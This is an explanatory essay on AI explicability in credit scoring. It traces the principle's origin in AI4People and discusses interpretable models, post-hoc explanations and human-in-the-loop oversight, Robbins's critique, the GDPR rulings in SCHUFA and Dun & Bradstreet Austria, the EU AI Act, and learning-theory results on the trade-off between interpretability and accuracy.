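# Explicable AI with people in the loop: what explicability requires and where it conflicts with performance

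## Explicability, black boxes and the people in the loop

Explicability is the principle that people should be able to find out how an AI system works and who is responsible for how it works. A European expert group proposed it under that name in 2018, and international guidelines soon adopted it. Explicability may reduce performance, because a model that people can understand may be less accurate than one they can't, and people who check a model's outputs take time and make mistakes.

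An explanation of a model's decision that satisfies one person may be useless to another. Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a model trained on the records of past borrowers, and refuses an applicant because her score falls below the cut-off. She wants to know what counted against her and what she would have to change. The loan officer who signs the letter wants to know whether to trust this particular score or whether something odd in the file has distorted it. The bank's auditor needs to see how the model treats thousands of applicants, and whether two people who differ only in their postcode get different answers. Members of the public will never see the file, but they have a stake in whether banks should lend this way at all and in who bears the losses when the model is wrong.

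### A fifth principle

The term "explicability" comes from AI4People, a project that the institute Atomium–EISMD launched in February 2018 to draft recommendations for a "Good AI Society". Many organisations had already published principles for AI, so Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) merged existing lists in *AI4People* instead of writing a new one. They used six documents: the Asilomar AI Principles, from a conference in January 2017; the Montreal Declaration; *Ethically Aligned Design*, from the engineering association IEEE; a statement by the European Commission's ethics advisers; a report by a House of Lords committee; and the tenets of the Partnership on AI, whose members include companies, academics and civil society groups.

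Together these yielded 47 principles, after some were excluded. *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) leaves out five of Asilomar's 23 principles because they concern research practice, and keeps only three of the Partnership's eight tenets.

Much of what was left fitted the four principles of bioethics: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy (let people decide for themselves) and justice (share benefits and burdens fairly). All six documents also included a demand that these principles did not cover, to understand how AI systems reach decisions and to hold someone to account for them. The drafters used different words for it: Asilomar has "transparency", the House of Lords committee "intelligibility", and IEEE both "transparency" and "accountability". For the Commission's ethics advisers, the 2018 paper gives "accountability"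 and the 2019 paper "transparency", which shows how loosely the labels were applied. Floridi and colleagues combined the two demands into one principle, made up of intelligibility ("how does it work?") and accountability ("who is responsible for the way it works?").

Floridi and colleagues explain why bioethics did not already have a principle of explicability by pointing to a difference in roles. In a clinic, everyone knows who is the doctor and who is the patient. With AI, a small number of people design systems that change the lives of nearly everyone else, and the same person can be in both groups. For example, a data scientist who built a bank's model may later apply for a mortgage.

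Explicability is supposed to make the other four principles workable, as the loan example shows. Nobody can judge whether the model does good or harm without seeing what it does, for instance whether it extends credit to people whom older methods overlooked or concentrates refusals in one district. To protect autonomy, Floridi and colleagues want people to keep the power to choose which decisions to delegate to a machine, and to take them back. A bank cannot make that choice sensibly unless it knows how the model would act in its officers' place. Justice requires that someone answer for a bad outcome, and identifying that person takes some understanding of why it happened. Who is at fault depends on whether a clerk mistyped the applicant's income or the training data carried old discrimination forward.

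A system can meet one half of explicability, intelligibility or accountability, without the other. A bank could promise to compensate every wrongly refused applicant without knowing why its model errs, or publish a clear rule but leave applicants nobody to complain to. The AI4People recommendations therefore ask for both a "factual, direct, and clear explanation" for individuals and a redress process that allocates responsibility to named people or organisations. Floridi and Cowls also distinguish the intelligibility that non-experts such as customers need from what experts such as engineers need, so an applicant and an auditor would need different explanations.

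The derivation is good evidence that people drafting AI principles in 2017 and 2018 shared a worry, but weaker evidence that they had the right remedy. Floridi and Cowls acknowledge that all six documents came from global initiatives or Western liberal democracies. They also report that the European Commission's expert group largely adopted the five principles in its 2019 guidelines, which then influenced an OECD recommendation reaching 42 countries. This is evidence of influence more than of independent confirmation, since Floridi chaired AI4People and sat on the Commission's group, as the paper discloses.

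### Why a model is a black box

A model is a black box when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Sometimes the cause is secrecy. The bank may withhold its scoring method to protect a trade secret or to stop applicants from gaming it. The auditor can still read everything, so the model is opaque only to outsiders. Disclosure solves this problem, and Floridi and colleagues recommend procedures for disclosure in court, including of commercially sensitive information. Where disclosure is too dangerous, they suggest technical substitutes such as zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that could let the bank prove a claim about its model without revealing the model.

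Disclosure does little to help readers without technical training. If a bank published the code and parameters of the model it uses to assess applicants, a competent engineer might understand some of it immediately, but most applicants would know no more than before. They need an explanation in plain language, or an expert to read the material for them.

The scale and form of learned models also prevent engineers from explaining a decision. A training procedure, rather than a person writing rules, adjusts the model's numerical parameters until its outputs match past outcomes as closely as possible. The result may combine 300 entries from an application through several hundred decision trees or a neural network with millions of weights. The effect of income then depends on age, length of employment and dozens of other entries. The engineer can print every weight and repeat every multiplication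 that led to the refusal, and still have no account short enough for anyone to check.

Floridi and colleagues do not distinguish these causes when they describe AI's workings as often "invisible or unintelligible" to all but experts. The distinction matters because addressing each cause requires the bank to give up something different. Ending secrecy may lose the bank a commercial advantage, but it doesn't change the model's accuracy unless applicants start gaming it. Translation takes money and effort. Only complexity in the model itself might require the bank to give up accuracy to make the model understandable.

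### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

A bank whose own engineers cannot follow its model can replace the model, or keep it and add an explanation.

The replacement would be an interpretable model, simple or structured enough that a person can follow how it reaches an output. The standard example is a short rule list. A lender might first refuse anyone who missed two payments in the past year, then refuse anyone whose debt repayments exceed 40% of income, and approve everyone else. If the applicant is refused because her repayments come to 46% of her income, that is the whole reason, and she can check the arithmetic. Interpretability is a matter of degree, though, and a list of 2,000 such rules would be as hard to understand as many black boxes.

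A post-hoc explanation keeps the black box and uses a separate method to explain its output afterwards. To explain why the model *f* refused the application *x*, one common method makes many slightly altered copies of *x*, runs them through *f*, and fits a simple formula *g* to the scores, so that *g*(*z*) ≈ *f*(*z*) for applications *z* close to *x*. The explanation is the weight that *g* gives to each factor, such as income or existing debt. Another method searches for the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. The applicant might then learn that she would have got the loan with €4,000 more in annual income.

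Because *g* is a different object from *f*, it can misrepresent how *f* works. Suppose the black box relies heavily on postcode, and postcode tracks income closely in the bank's data. Depending on how the method makes its altered copies, it may attribute postcode's effect to income. The officer then reads a sensible-sounding reason, and the auditor misses a possible case of discrimination. Such an explanation is plausible but lacks faithfulness, which is the extent to which an explanation describes what actually produced the output. The €4,000 statement can be exactly true of *f* and still leave out nearly everything about how *f* works. A rule list is faithful because the applicant reads the same rule that the computer ran, although that rule can still be a bad one.

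### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Intelligibility is of little use unless someone can act on it, and the various "loops" describe where that person stands. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has short definitions of the main arrangements, which look like this in the bank:

- **Human-in-the-loop:** a person can intervene in every decision cycle. The officer reads each file and confirms or overturns the model's output. The Commission adds that in many cases this is "neither possible nor desirable".
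- **Human-on-the-loop:** people can intervene while designing the system and then monitor it in operation. The model decides by itself, and the officer watches the stream of refusals and steps in when something looks wrong.
- **Human-in-command:** people oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its economic, social and legal effects, and decide when and how to use it. The bank's board might take the model out of mortgage lending altogether.

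The last comes close to the power to decide what to delegate, which Floridi and colleagues treat as central to autonomy. The Commission's rule of thumb for all of them is that the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

The idea of a person in the loop is much older than machine learning. In the 1960s, engineers who operated machinery at a distance, as on the Surveyor missions to the Moon, struggled with the delay between a command and its visible effect. According to a National Academies account, Ferrell and Sheridan worked on a way around this in 1967 called supervisory control, in which the operator gives instructions and the remote machine makes the quick corrections itself. This helped even without a delay, when the machine had to react faster than the operator could to avoid a collision or keep hold of an object. *Human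 and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the same problem for undersea vehicles with different degrees of automation. The roboticist Fong describes a sliding scale from manual driving by joystick to supervisory control.

Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, quotes Sheridan's definition, in which operators program a computer from time to time and continually receive information from it, while the computer itself closes the control loop. Because Sheridan's supervisor does not approve each output, the Commission's definitions would class this role as human-on-the-loop, although Rahwan and others trace the term human-in-the-loop to Sheridan. In machine learning, the term also refers to people whose feedback improves a model, and Rahwan includes anyone who marks an email as spam. A bank that advertises "a human in the loop" therefore tells customers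 little unless it also explains what that person sees and can change.

Rahwan gives the human in the loop two functions. One is to catch misbehaviour and correct it. In his example, from credit scoring, someone enters an applicant's age wrongly, the system classes an adult as ineligible, and an officer notices the mistake from the photograph. The officer can do this without understanding the model, because the photograph supplies information that the model lacks. But if the model marked people down for a gap in employment that was really parental leave, the photograph would not reveal this, and an officer who saw only a score would probably sign the refusal.

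The other function is to be accountable for the system's mistakes. Rahwan argues that a person who bears the consequences of those mistakes has a reason to keep them few. That person may work close to each decision, like a drone operator, or far from it, like the programmers who spend years developing an autonomous car. A bank can easily fill this role without filling the other. An officer who signs 200 refusals a day can take the blame for any of them but has time to examine almost none. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described this problem in jobs that gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

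Rahwan describes human-in-the-loop control as serving goals that nobody contests, such as landing a plane safely. A stricter lending rule, by contrast, protects the bank's depositors but shuts out some borrowers who would have repaid. For systems with such broad effects, Rahwan proposes society-in-the-loop, which adds a social contract in which the public negotiates the values that a system serves and monitors whether it complies.

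### Two senses of performance

The Commission concedes that trade-offs between its requirements for trustworthy AI, which include transparency and technical robustness, are often unavoidable. But the effect of explicability on performance depends on whether one measures the model or the whole system. Model performance is how well the model does its task alone, usually measured as accuracy. System performance is how well the model and the people around it do together, counting errors, time and cost.

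Suppose the bank tries two models on the same 1,000 applications, with an officer reviewing every output. The figures are invented, and they assume that the bank eventually learns the right answer in each case. (Real banks do not, because a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay.)

| | Black box, score only | Rule list, reasons visible |
|---|---|---|
| Model's errors | 80 | 100 |
| Errors the officer corrects | 15 | 45 |
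| Correct outputs the officer wrongly overturns | 10 | 5 |
| Errors left at the end | 75 | 60 |
| Model accuracy | 92% | 90% |
| Accuracy of model and officer together | 92.5% | 94% |

Switching from the black box to the rule list lowers the model's accuracy by two points but raises the accuracy of the bank's final decisions by one and a half points, because the officer can compare each reason with the file.

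The comparison should also include reviewers' time. If checking a reason against the file takes six minutes and glancing at a score takes two, the rule list adds about 67 hours of work per 1,000 applications, or nearly four and a half hours for each error avoided. That extra work is probably worthwhile for mortgages but may not be for small overdrafts.

These results depend on how many errors the officer corrects. If he corrects only 25 of the rule list's errors instead of 45, 80 remain, and the rule list is worse on both measures. An explanation also may not make him more careful. Suppose the bank keeps the black box and adds a post-hoc explanation to each score. Model accuracy stays at 92% because the model hasn't changed. The officer may now catch more of its errors, or he may find the explanations so reasonable that he stops checking. Psychologists call the second tendency automation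 bias, which means accepting a machine's output even when it is wrong.

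## What must be explained, and to whom: arguments, statutes and rulings

A bank may choose to explain its loan refusals because doing so helps its officers catch more mistakes. A principle of explicability would oblige it to explain them even if that made its lending decisions worse. Philosophers disagree about whether using AI creates such an obligation. EU law already imposes one for some decisions, and in two cases about credit scores, the EU's highest court has clarified what a company must tell the person it assessed.

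### The decision or the machine

Explanations can be useful without anyone having a right to them. *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) gives the example of a weather model. Forecasters might learn something from an explanation of its predictions, but they wrong nobody by using accurate predictions they can't explain. Refusing a loan is different, because it can harm the applicant and a model nobody understands may have counted her skin colour against her. Robbins therefore sees explicability as a way to keep "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. In his sense, people have that control when they know enough to accept, disregard, challenge or overrule an output.

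This purpose determines what an explanation must contain. Suppose the bank tells its officer that an application resembled past ones that ended in default. That describes how nearly any such model works and gives him nothing to judge. He needs to know which considerations counted in this case, such as a high ratio of debt to income. Knowing that the model is usually right isn't enough, because it may reach a right answer for a bad reason. Robbins imagines a player who chooses a chess move because it makes the board look more balanced. Even if that move is the best one available, nobody should rely on the player's advice in the next game.

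Robbins also concludes that the explanation should go to the person who uses the model, since that person has to exercise the control. A patient can do little with a heat map of the areas in a brain scan that led to a diagnosis, but a physician can compare it with medical practice. The refused applicant may likewise not know whether her debt ratio was high enough to justify a refusal. Robbins allows that the applicant may need an explanation for other purposes, such as contesting a mistake or learning what to change. EU data protection law puts these other purposes first.

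Robbins bases his main objection on his daughter's behaviour. He demands a reason when she hits her brother, but not when she suddenly starts dancing. The same child made both decisions, so the demand for a reason must come from what she did and whom it hurt. It would be absurd to require children to be explicable in everything they do, and Robbins thinks it is equally mistaken to require this of AI. A mortgage refusal calls for reasons whether it comes from a neural network, a clerk or a committee.

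Drafters of AI principles often limit them to decisions that significantly affect people. Robbins argues that in doing so they concede the objection they seem to answer. Once someone has specified which decisions require reasons, the list applies to every decision-maker, and the principle is no longer about AI. Without the limit, designers might have to use weaker, hand-written rules for tasks where nobody needs reasons. One such task is flagging possible card fraud, because the customer can simply confirm that she made the payment.

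Another of Robbins's examples is software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. According to the figures he cites, it was 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster. He considers it harmless because a patient whose cardiac arrest it misses is no worse off than without the software. In a footnote, however, he mentions the worry that operators might come to assume nothing is wrong unless the software raises an alarm. They could then miss an emergency they would have recognised on their own. The risk of an unexplained output therefore depends partly on how people respond to it, so testing the software alone cannot determine that risk.

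The "catch" in Robbins's title concerns decisions that do require reasons. To use an explanation, the officer must know which considerations are acceptable. He should reject the output if the model refused an applicant because she is short and lives in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin, but he can let an approval stand if it was based on her debts being low compared with her savings. But a bank that already knows which considerations are acceptable could write them into an ordinary program instead of using machine learning.

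If nobody knows which considerations are acceptable, an explanation can't justify the decision. Robbins imagines a diagnostic model that relies on a very specific eye colour. Doctors would first have to test whether eye colour indicates the disease, and if it did, they could put that into an ordinary program. He concludes that nobody should use opaque machine learning for decisions that require explanations, such as those about loans.

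The catch is weaker than it looks, because a bank can list acceptable considerations without knowing how to combine them into a lending rule. Suppose it approves ten factors, among them income, existing debt and length of employment, and divides each into five bands, giving 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible profiles. The bank's staff may agree on all ten factors and still not know how much extra income makes up for a short job history. A learning method can estimate this from records of past repayments. An officer can also recognise a bad reason without having a complete list of good ones.

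Robbins could answer that the bank should let a training procedure set the weights for its ten factors and publish the result as a table of points. The table would be an interpretable model, so the officer would need no separate explanation. The catch would then be an objection to black boxes with post-hoc explanations, if the table predicts repayment about as well as they do. Robbins doubts that explicable models can match opaque ones, but he cites "widespread acknowledgement" of a trade-off rather than measurements.

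### Why treat AI differently?

Other critics call the principle superfluous. Doctors who must avoid harm, respect patients' choices and treat people fairly already have reasons to understand their instruments, so explicability seems to add nothing to the four principles of bioethics. Its defenders reply that explicability is an enabling principle, which serves other principles but still deserves its own place. Supporters of different moral theories could accept it, because they all agree that professionals must understand their tools to be responsible for the harm those tools cause.

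The defenders also reply to Robbins's complaint that the principle singles out AI. An experienced loan officer may be unable to say why a file worried him, and psychologists have found that the reasons people give often differ from what caused their decisions. But the officer learned his trade from a manual, colleagues and years of correction, which an outsider can study to find out what probably guided him. People choose a model's data and settings too, but the patterns it learns need not match any standard that a profession has examined and taught.

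This works better for the officer's training than for his prejudices, because those aren't written in any manual. It still shows that the two positions are compatible. The consequences of a decision determine whether anyone deserves an explanation, and using a black box makes the explanation harder to give. A principle aimed at AI can be a reasonable precaution against that difficulty without requiring every chess program to explain its moves.

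A different challenge comes from medicine, where explanations have often been a poor guide to what works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. Convincing theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials refuted this. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, and more of them developed cancer and died than in the comparison group.

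If doctors may use a well-tested drug without knowing how it works, they should arguably be allowed to use a well-tested model without knowing how it works too. Requiring a simpler but less accurate model would lead to missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests. On this view, regulators should approve a model for a specific task, as they approve a drug for specific conditions. Its developers should test it on data from several settings and compare it with standard care in a trial, and hospitals should keep checking it afterwards.

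Supporters of explicability and supporters of testing draw different lessons from a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It learned from hospital records that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment saved lives. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma. Supporters of explicability worry that an opaque model may hide other mistakes of this kind. Those who favor testing argue that the model correctly predicted who would die under usual care, and that the mistake would be to use that prediction to decide who needs care.

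Testing accuracy on similar records would not have revealed the problem. Finding it required either inspecting what the model had learned about asthma or running a trial of the admission policy. The trial is more reliable because it measures what happens to patients, but inspecting the model is quicker and puts nobody at risk.

The comparison with drugs also fits lending less well than medicine. A bank can't fully test its refusals, because refused applicants never get a loan to repay. A patient who takes a poorly understood drug accepts the risk for her own benefit, but a refused applicant gains nothing from the model's accuracy about other people and wants to know whether the bank got her own case wrong. Even in medicine, the case for unexplained models has limits. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments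 on both sides, finds compelling reasons against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explainability.

### The Expert Group's compromise

The European Commission's advisers adopted a flexible version of the principle before Robbins published his criticism. The EU High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) set out four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The guidelines, which are not binding, call for open communication about a system's capabilities and purpose, and for decisions that are explainable, as far as possible, to the people they affect directly or indirectly. The group argues that nobody can properly contest a decision without this information.

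How much explicability a system needs depends on the context and on how serious the consequences of a wrong output are. The guidelines contrast poor shopping recommendations, which raise little ethical concern, with a system that assesses whether an offender should get parole. This answers part of Robbins's objection because it ties the demand for explicability to the decision being made, although the group still treats explicability as a principle for AI.

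The EU High-Level Expert Group on AI also accepts that people cannot always explain why a model produced a particular output. For such black boxes, it proposes other measures, including traceability and auditability. Traceability means developers document the data, the methods and the system's decisions so that someone can reconstruct what happened. Auditability means internal or external auditors can assess the algorithms, data and design. A bank could meet both requirements and still be unable to tell the applicant why it refused her. Its auditor might discover that the model refuses too many people from one district, but that finding would help future applicants more than her.

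The guidelines acknowledge that making a system more explainable may reduce its accuracy, and that increasing its accuracy may make it harder to explain. They still state that when a system significantly affects people's lives, people should be able to demand a suitable explanation that is timely and adapted to its audience, whether a layperson, regulator or researcher. They do not specify how much accuracy a developer should give up to provide one.

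### The GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Applicants can enforce their rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. A company may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

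Under Article 15(1)(h), anyone can ask an organisation that holds data about her whether it makes automated decisions of this kind. If it does, it must give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and tell her the significance and expected consequences of the processing for her. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to provide the same information without being asked.

Companies could use the word "solely" to evade the rule. If one company calculates a score and another company's employee signs the refusal, each can deny having made an automated decision. The EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), dealt with this arrangement in the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and passes the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about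 her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong.

SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its methods. It refused to reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them, because these were trade secrets, and added that its business partners made the actual decisions. The data protection authority rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22.

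The CJEU answered that it could, after checking three conditions:

- **There must be a decision.** The regulation does not define the term, and the judges read it broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
- **The decision must rest solely on automated processing.** Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, and the question from Wiesbaden described the calculation as automated.
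- **The effect must be legal or similarly significant.** According to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score was too low.

The ruling therefore covers an automated credit score when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The judges supported this reading by noting that, under a narrower one, the agency would not have to explain the score to the applicant. The lender would have to, but it couldn't, because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculates scores.

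Under the ruling, a decision can fall under Article 22 even if a person signs it at the end of the process. But the CJEU set no numerical threshold for drawing strongly on a score. In the invented comparison of the bank's two models, the officer changed 25 of the black box's 1,000 outputs. A court could not tell from that figure alone whether he relied on the model, since he might have examined every file and agreed with the other 975 outputs. It would also need to know how he worked and what he would have decided without seeing a score.

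The case also involved two separate companies, SCHUFA and the lender, rather than a bank using its own model, so the ruling does not establish that every internal score is a decision in itself. The judges did not decide whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful. They left the court in Wiesbaden, which had serious doubts, to determine whether German law authorised it.

### What counts as an adequate explanation

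The SCHUFA ruling identified who owed an explanation but specified little about what it should contain. The CJEU answered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a dispute over a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. The operator turned down a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic involved, and the company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy exempted it from disclosing more.

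In 2019 an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had neither explained the score sufficiently nor justified its failure to do so. The company had told CK that it gave "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data about her. The information it sent her also suggested that her credit standing was very good, although the operator had received the opposite assessment. When CK tried to enforce the judgment, the city of Vienna held that the company had already done enough, so she went to court again.

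The Viennese court appointed an expert to work out what the company would have to disclose. His list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her verify this, he also wanted a list of scores calculated under the same rule during the six months before and after hers. The court then asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required.

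The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". Scholars had disputed this, partly because only recital 71, in the preamble, mentions obtaining an explanation of a decision. The judges reasoned from the purpose of the right. A person must understand the reasons for a decision before she can usefully exercise her Article 22 rights to express her view of it and contest it.

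The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, however complex the calculation is. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this duty, because an ordinary reader couldn't follow either. The judges suggested that the company could tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result.

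If a local court agreed with that suggestion, the bank could comply without replacing its black-box model. It could tell the applicant that €4,000 more in annual income would have got her the loan, even though this reveals little about how the model works.

But the words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that merely sounds reasonable. If a post-hoc method attributes the effect of postcode to income, the bank has given a false account of its procedure. CK received a description of equal weights that didn't match the assessment used against her, and the judges held that the company must explain the difference. The law therefore requires some faithfulness as well as simplicity, and a company with a complex model will struggle to provide both.

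CK also needed a way to check whether the explanation was true. The judges did not give her a right to inspect everything on the expert's list. If a company believes that an answer would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much she may see. An official or judge can therefore examine the formula even if the applicant receives only a summary. The CJEU also held that the GDPR does not allow a general exclusion like Austria's, which normally denied people access whenever it would endanger a trade secret.

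In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR that would affect both articles. One would let companies treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even when a person could have made it, which would make it easier to automate lending. Another would let companies refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data, which could give companies a new ground for resisting requests like CK's.

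### The AI Act

The GDPR mainly protects the person whose data a company processes. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds duties towards the people who work with a system. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, who uses it. If the bank buys its model from a software company, that company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

The Act's strictest general requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI in certain regulated products and in the uses listed in Annex III. The list includes assessing people's creditworthiness but exempts detecting financial fraud, which fits Robbins's view that nobody needs an explanation for a fraud alert. However, Annex III also covers systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, so the cardiac arrest software that he considered harmless would probably count as high-risk.

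**Article 13** requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and human oversight measures. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe how the system can help explain its output. The article does not ban black boxes, and a provider may be able to comply with a complex model if its users get enough help to interpret the results.

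**Article 14** requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
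- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The Act goes further for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although legislators can make exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

**Article 26** sets out the deployer's duties. The bank must follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months in most cases. It must tell people when it uses an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about them. An employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at work.

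These provisions come close to Robbins's idea that explanations should go to whoever exercises control. They also limit how much the bank can cut reviewing time, because an officer with authority to override the model but only thirty seconds per file would hardly have the support that Article 26 requires.

**Article 86** gives an affected person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a deployer bases the decision on the output of an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

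The right in Article 86 covers decisions that are not solely automated, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR. The applicant could ask for an explanation even if an officer had studied her file for an hour and used the score as one consideration among several. But an explanation of the system's role may tell her less than an account of how it processed her data. Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so she would rely on the GDPR for an explanation of a fully automated refusal.

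Most of these duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay does not affect the GDPR, so companies that score borrowers must already provide the explanations that the CJEU described.

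### When a person's involvement counts

The British Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 addresses token signatures by defining a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone who applies this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. If an officer approves scores without looking at the files, the decision would probably count as solely automated, even if the officer works for the bank that built the model. The British test covers that situation more directly than the SCHUFA ruling does.

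The British rules are looser and generally let companies make decisions with significant effects by automation alone, with tighter limits for sensitive information such as health data. The company must tell people about such decisions and let them comment, have a person intervene and contest the result. California's 2026 limit on dismissals by AI alone raises the same difficulty for employers, because a manager who merely confirms the system's recommendation changes little for the person losing the job.

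The table sets out who should receive what. The first two rows contain ethical positions, and the rest are legal duties.

| Recipient | What they should receive | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The person using the model, such as a loan officer or physician | The considerations behind an output, where the decision requires reasons | Robbins |
| People whom a system affects, directly or indirectly | An explanation suited to their expertise; for black boxes, safeguards such as traceability and auditability | EU High-Level Expert Group on AI |
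| A person facing a significant, solely automated decision | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and the significance and expected consequences | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h); CJEU in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* |
| A person whose credit score a lender strongly relies on | The same information, from the agency that calculated the score | GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22; CJEU in SCHUFA |
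| A data protection authority or court | Information that the company wants to withhold as a trade secret or as other people's data | CJEU in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* |
| The deployer of a high-risk system | Instructions and enough transparency to interpret the output | AI Act, Article 13 |
| The overseer of a high-risk system | The means to understand its limits, interpret its output and override it | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |
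| A person about whom a deployer makes decisions with a system from Annex III | Notice that the deployer uses the system | AI Act, Article 26 |
| A person whom such a decision significantly harms, in her own view | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | AI Act, Article 86 |
| A person in the UK facing a significant, solely automated decision | Information about the decision and a way to contest it | Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 |

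## When interpretability must cost accuracy: formal results

Robbins and the EU's expert group both believed that making a model explicable may reduce its accuracy. A short piece of mathematics supports part of this belief. Suppose the bank's analysts will consider any model in a large set *H*, and a loan officer could follow only some of these models, which form the subset *I*. Let *R*(*h*) be the error rate of model *h* on future applications. Then

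min *R*(*h*) for *h* in *H* ≤ min *R*(*h*) for *h* in *I*

The best model overall cannot make more errors than the best interpretable model, because every model in *I* also belongs to *H*. If the analysts are comparing neural networks with rule lists, *H* can contain both. The inequality holds for any definition of interpretability, but the two sides may be equal. It also compares the best possible models, which the bank cannot identify. The bank has only the model that its training procedure selected using a limited number of past loans.

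### The best model and the learned model

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, treat a demand for interpretability as a restriction on learning. They assume that the learner practises empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the allowed model with the fewest errors on the training data. The error rate of the chosen model then has two parts:

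error of the learned model = approximation error + estimation error

Approximation error here means the lowest error rate that any model in the set could achieve. It includes unavoidable mistakes, such as approving a borrower who later falls ill and can't repay. Estimation error is the extra error that comes from learning from a limited sample. For example, if the five applicants in the records who rent a garage all happened to default, a flexible model may learn to treat renting a garage as a sign of default.

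The following figures are invented. They compare a black box with a rule list, trained on the same cases.

| Training cases | Model | Approximation error | Estimation error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Black box | 10.0% | 2.5 points | 12.5% |
| 1,000 | Rule list | 11.5% | 0.5 points | 12.0% |
| 100,000 | Black box | 10.0% | 0.2 points | 10.2% |
| 100,000 | Rule list | 11.5% | 0.05 points | 11.55% |

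With 1,000 cases, the rule list is more accurate, even though the best black box is 1.5 points better than the best rule list. By choosing the rule list, the bank gives up those 1.5 points but reduces estimation error by 2 points. With 100,000 cases, the reduction is only 0.15 points, so the black box is more accurate.

Statistical learning theory explains why more data favours the larger set. Let *G* be the largest gap, across all models in the set, between a model's error rate on the training data and its error rate on future cases. In training, the learned model may look better than it is by up to *G*, and the best model may look worse than it is by up to *G*, so the learned model is at most 2*G* worse than the best one.

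*G* depends on how flexible the set is. One measure of flexibility is the VC dimension *d*, the largest number of cases for which the set can reproduce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. With *m* training cases, *G* is very likely to be below a constant times √(*d*/*m*), leaving aside a small term for the level of confidence. A hundred times as much data cuts this limit to a tenth, and the estimation errors in the table shrink by roughly the same factor. If they fell at exactly this rate, the black box would overtake the rule list at about 1,800 cases.

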